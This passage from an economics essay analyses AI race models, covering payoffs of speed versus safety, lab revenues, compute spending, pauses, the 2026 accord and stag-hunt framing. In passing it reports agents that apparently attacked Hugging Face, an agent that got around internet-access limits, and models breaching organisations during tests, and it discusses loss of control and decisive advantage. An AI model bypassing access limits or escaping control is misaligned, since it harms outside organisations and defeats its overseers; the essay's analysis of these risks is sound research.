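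The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality would then be enough to push the labs past half of their computing power. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That is reasonable, but how much higher is another judgement. The claim that the contest explains most of the race therefore holds only if the danger is large.

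### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

In Gan's model, if each lab published its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Publication would end the contest because no lab could get ahead. It would also remove the hazard externality, because when all three labs share one frontier, each lab's research advances and endangers them all equally, so the lab weighs progress against danger in the right proportion.

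Free copying made firms research too slowly in Doraszelski's model, but labs in Gan's model pay nothing extra for research, so they have no reason to leave it to one another. Real labs also tend to publish late and omit details, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's model covers catastrophes caused by AI that escapes its developers' control, so it does not count the risk that people will misuse a published system.

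A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If it adopts the rule's share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Gan's labs each choose one constant share for the whole period, so a lab cannot offer to slow down for as long as its rivals do. Such conditional offers sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's work.

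A common rule also needs monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could sustain a voluntary pause. The trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so by month 24 catching up in secret would take only 5.7 months.

The leader then has less time to notice and respond, and deterring a breach takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, a pause is worth its monitoring cost only until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than either limit. Gan's payoffs are assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible as long as chips keep accumulating. Fudenberg and Koh leave it out by keeping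 the delay in news constant.

### The events of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

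That reading fits firms that want to stop as soon as their rivals stop, but firms that would cheat on a pause may also want one that binds everybody. Mina and Joe would both have signed an enforceable pact to drive normally, although each gained by speeding whatever the other did. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits their case at least as well, because firms that only need to see each other stop do not need enforcement. A company also gives up nothing by making a remark on a stage.

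The training pauses were a bigger sacrifice. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The month before, its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

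Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident of its own. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The companies may therefore have paused to fix their own security and protect their reputations, not because a shared danger had come to outweigh the profit from continuing. The August pauses came close together, but that does not show that one company was responding to the other. The pauses were also partial and temporary, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop permanently.

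In September, Amodei called for slower development at the frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Yeni Şafak (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. This matches Fudenberg and Koh's remedy for hidden progress. But the pledges don't commit the labs to slowing down. To test the model, researchers would need to see whether labs slow down once evaluators are in place, and whether a lab that speeds up leads its rivals to speed up too.

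On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits could still make the labs safer. If they led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would race harder. With a common rule on speed as well, the same safety effort would cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent.

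Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a similar gain for a regulated lab without rivals. If the extra safety work takes computing power only from serving customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent and no capability is delayed.

A slowdown after the accord would be evidence against Gan's prediction and for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can keep a voluntary promise because each would respond to a breach by racing. Continued racing would be consistent with both, because racing is also an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model over a wide range of dangers. Even a slowdown would be hard to interpret, because a summer of security failures gave the labs separate reasons to be careful.

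## Whether the AI race fits the models' assumptions

A patent race has one winner and one finishing date, and many AI race models keep these features. Companies that sell AI by subscription may instead share a market, as airlines do, and a lab that expects to make good profits in second place has less reason to rush.

### What second place is worth

In the two-lab model where speed costs safety, the loser got nothing. Suppose instead that the loser's product still earns a fraction k of what the winner's earns, unless a catastrophe ruins both. If the labs put shares x and y of their effort into speed, the first lab's expected payoff is

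[x/(x + y)]·(1 − x) + [y/(x + y)]·(1 − y)·k.

When the labs are alike, the gain from better odds equals the cost of lower safety at (1 − x)(1 − k)/(4x) = 1/2, which gives

x = (1 − k) / (3 − k).

| Loser's payoff as a share of the winner's (k) | Effort put into speed | Chance that the winner's system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 89% |

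In Armstrong's terms, enmity is 1 − k, where k is the loser's payoff divided by the winner's. Only this ratio matters, so if the labs split a fixed market 75 to 25, k is one third and safety is 75 percent.

### How the market divides

The two labs with the best-known sales are Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives their revenue in 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Smaller as a share of larger |
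|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 83% |
| Second | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 59% |

Anthropic reported its third-quarter figure, and the two earlier ones are calculated from its half-year total and growth rates. OpenAI's figures are unaudited. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) takes them from The Information, a technology news site, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits the last one to an unnamed person. Such reports can be badly wrong. In October, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, after earlier reports of about $70 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

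The gap between the companies is also partly due to accounting differences. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

On these figures, the winner does not take most of the market, and the lead changed hands within a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, even as Anthropic was overtaking it. If k were 0.6, roughly the ratio in the third quarter, safety in the model would be 83 percent.

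But in the models the prize comes at the end of the race, so today's revenue doesn't measure it. Share prices reflect expectations about the future, but they don't show whether one company will take the whole market either. After Anthropic's first day on the stock market in November, investors valued it at $1.8 trillion and OpenAI at $1.27 trillion. Investors might expect the two to share the market in about that proportion, or they might expect one of the two to take everything and give Anthropic a 59 percent chance.

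### How easily customers leave

Whether a lead lasts depends on how easily customers can change suppliers. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman contrasts AI with social networks, where users needed to be on the same platform as one another. One person can use ChatGPT while a colleague uses Claude, and so far switching is fairly easy.

Anthropic's contracts support his argument. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years, which suggests it is worried about losing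 them.

Few of Anthropic's customers seem to have left so far. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 by September, even after allowing for those who cut back or quit. But businesses were using far more AI of every kind that year, so the figure cannot show what they would do if a rival were clearly better. The third quarter's results hint that some might switch. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 percent, while OpenAI's rose from 18 to almost 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. OpenAI had also cut its prices, so customers may have been moving to the cheaper model.

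Easy switching does not necessarily make a race safer. It shortens the reward for being ahead, but it also means that a small edge in quality can win many customers at once, which is what high decisiveness means. For any m, the two-lab formula becomes

x = m(1 − k) / (2 + m(1 − k)).

With k at 0.6 and m at 1, safety is 83 percent. If easy switching raised m to 2.5, safety would fall to 67 percent, the same as when m is 1 and the loser gets nothing.

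Customers can also move to *open-weight models*, which anyone may download and run. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that these can be cheaper and that the leading labs have to keep customers from switching to them. The value of a lead then depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. At a 10 percent discount rate, a lead that earns $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion if it lasts forever, $9.5 billion if an open-weight model erases it after a year, and $4.9 billion if that happens after six months.

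Furman adds that many customers don't need the best model. He compares AI to cars whose top speed keeps rising, which matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else. On this view, companies are racing for a shrinking group of buyers. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military uses, where the second-best system may be useless. The gap between first and second prize may therefore be much wider for governments than for the companies that supply them.

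### Whether a lead could grow out of reach

The best argument that the winner of the AI race will take most of the prize depends on AI improving itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If progress speeds up as AI improves, a developer that stays the same number of months ahead will have a growing lead in ability.

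Suppose a lab's systems take six months to double in ability the first time, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Suppose also that a rival on the same path started six months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 4 times |
| 21 | 7 | 3 | 16 times |
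| 23 | 11 | 4 | 128 times |

If every doubling took six months, a leader at most six months ahead would never be more than twice as good as its rival. So the argument depends on whether AI research speeds up even as its problems get harder.

The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in ability would provide one. The leader would probably need to be many steps ahead, and followers have several ways to stay close. It may be cheaper to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. A follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one, or steal the model, because AI companies' security is well below what would stop a determined state. A government that feared being left behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

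Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that runaway improvement could open a large gap anyway. But they argue that nobody would hold a decisive advantage without still controlling their own AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. Anthropic partly agrees. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), it warned that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models improve faster than its safety work. The risk of losing control weakens the case for wanting to win, but not the prediction that labs will race, since a lab may be overconfident about keeping control.

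Labs' behaviour depends more on what they expect than on what is true. If two labs would end up with k at 0.6 but both believe that the winner takes everything, they choose the 67 percent safety of a winner-take-all race. Many powerful people hold that belief. Mills quotes a post by President Trump, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and Furman thinks that AI companies' valuations and spending make sense only if one firm comes to dominate.

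### One arrival or many

Furman also thinks the race has no finish line and that labs will go on racing. If so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would hesitate to call it a race, because they argue that a race needs a definite goal and that only a decisive advantage would provide one. For example, countries compete to grow richer, but there is no "GDP race".

A series of races gives each lab something to protect, because a catastrophe would also prevent the later races. Suppose that whenever a race ends safely, the same two labs start another, and that each prize counts 10 percent less than the one before. If the labs behave alike in every race, a place in the next race is worth 1.5 times the current prize. The loser of a safe race therefore gets 1.5 and the winner 2.5, so k is 0.6 and safety is 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for a single race.

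But each race now carries its own danger, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 31 percent after two races and 42 percent after three, compared with 33 percent in the single race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise stress that a first AGI might turn out harmless and a later, stronger one might not. If the prizes shrank faster, as Furman's car comparison suggests, the labs would have less to protect. With each prize worth half as much as the one before, safety would be 72 percent.

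A series also lets a lab punish a rival that breaks an agreement, so Fudenberg and Koh's models describe a series better than models in which each lab chooses once.

### What the spending shows

AI companies are spending so much that the race may look like a case of rent dissipation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue in that quarter, about one-eighth of what the four companies spent.

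That comparison does not measure waste, because data centres last for years and a quarter's purchases will earn revenue long after the quarter ends. The four companies also use them for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, that Amazon's rose 39 percent to $46 billion, and that Google had more demand for its data centres than it could meet. Part of the labs' spending is the cloud companies' revenue, so adding the two counts some money twice.

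The labs' own accounts are more relevant evidence. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to unaudited investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and described in Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. OpenAI's figure leaves out some costs, so the two losses are not strictly comparable.

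A loss may still be a sensible investment, since firms in a patent race also pay before they earn. It may also result from low prices. If a lab charges $6 million for a service that costs $10 million to provide, it loses $4 million, but its customers gain from the low price. Price wars can therefore reduce the labs' profits without using up the same amount of society's resources.

Spending on research is harder to classify. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and its computing for research at $9.7 billion. The Indian Express gives only $8.95 billion for all computing, so the two reports must be using different definitions. On either account, about three quarters or more of the spending on computing went to something other than serving customers. Some of that produced better models, which customers use, but some probably duplicated work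 at other labs, which a common owner would have avoided. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much was duplicated.

The labs' computing contracts resemble the lump sum in Loury's model more than the yearly bill in Lee and Wilde's, which a firm can stop paying. Kahn reports that Anthropic had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this even if its customers use little. The Indian Express cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion, some of it conditional. A lab that paused would still owe most of the money, so the contracts make a pause more expensive.

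Investors have begun to doubt that the spending will pay off for shareholders. The four large companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day in October after publishing their results. A build-out that disappoints shareholders can still be worth its cost to society if customers gain enough from it.

### A dilemma or a problem of trust

Many people who favour racing describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Mina and Joe were in one. If catastrophe is likely enough, the rivals may be in a *stag hunt* instead, in which each would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

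Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a lab, losing without a catastrophe is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each lab $900 billion. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and two racing labs are equally likely to win. The table gives a lab's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | The lab races alone | Both race | The lab holds back and the rival races |
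|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | +70 | +21.5 | −27 |
| 8% | 0 | +20 | −26 | −72 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −140 | −180 |

At 3 percent there is no dilemma, because the labs gain even if both race. At 8 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent each races only if it expects the other to. The boundaries are at about 5 and 10 percent, the same range as the AI researchers' median estimates that Gan cites. With these payoffs, experts who disagree only modestly about the danger would disagree about which game the labs are playing.

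The labs' public statements don't reveal which row they believe in. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list many risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down. In his reading, Anthropic also makes clear that it will not slow down alone, but a lab would take that position in either game.

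Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the case for racing and change the payoffs in three steps. They use numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

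They support the first step with five dangers: AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of shocks that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical safety research directly addresses only the first. If each danger had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent, and solving the first would lower it only to about 19 percent. The rest would have to be dealt with through laws, treaties and institutions, which change slowly. Racing also cuts the time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and finding a danger through testing does little good if the lab won't stop.

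Only the last step turns the game into a stag hunt, and it relies on the claim that cooperation would work well, which is the point in dispute. After the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The first step lowers the payoff when both race but not when one races alone, although a lone racer would face some of the same dangers. Lowering that payoff too would have strengthened the case for a stag hunt.

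The most serious reply is that the rival will race anyway. If so, most of the danger exists whatever a country does, and joining the race adds little danger while making defeat less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races gives others a reason to follow. As evidence that no race to AGI was yet under way, they pointed to low government investment, researchers who moved freely between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download.

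That evidence is about governments. Among companies, the contracts and spending of 2026 make it hard to believe that one lab's restraint would persuade all the others to stop. The reply therefore needs a direct answer in their case, and its strength depends on how much danger an extra racer adds. In the 20 percent row, a lab facing a certain racer loses $140 billion by joining and $180 billion by holding back, so it joins. But if joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to more than about 24 percent, the lab would do better to hold back, even though its rival would then win. If losing the race without a catastrophe also cost the lab $100 billion, the limit would rise to about 29 percent. People who fear defeat will therefore accept more danger, but not an unlimited amount, and nobody has measured how much a second racer adds.
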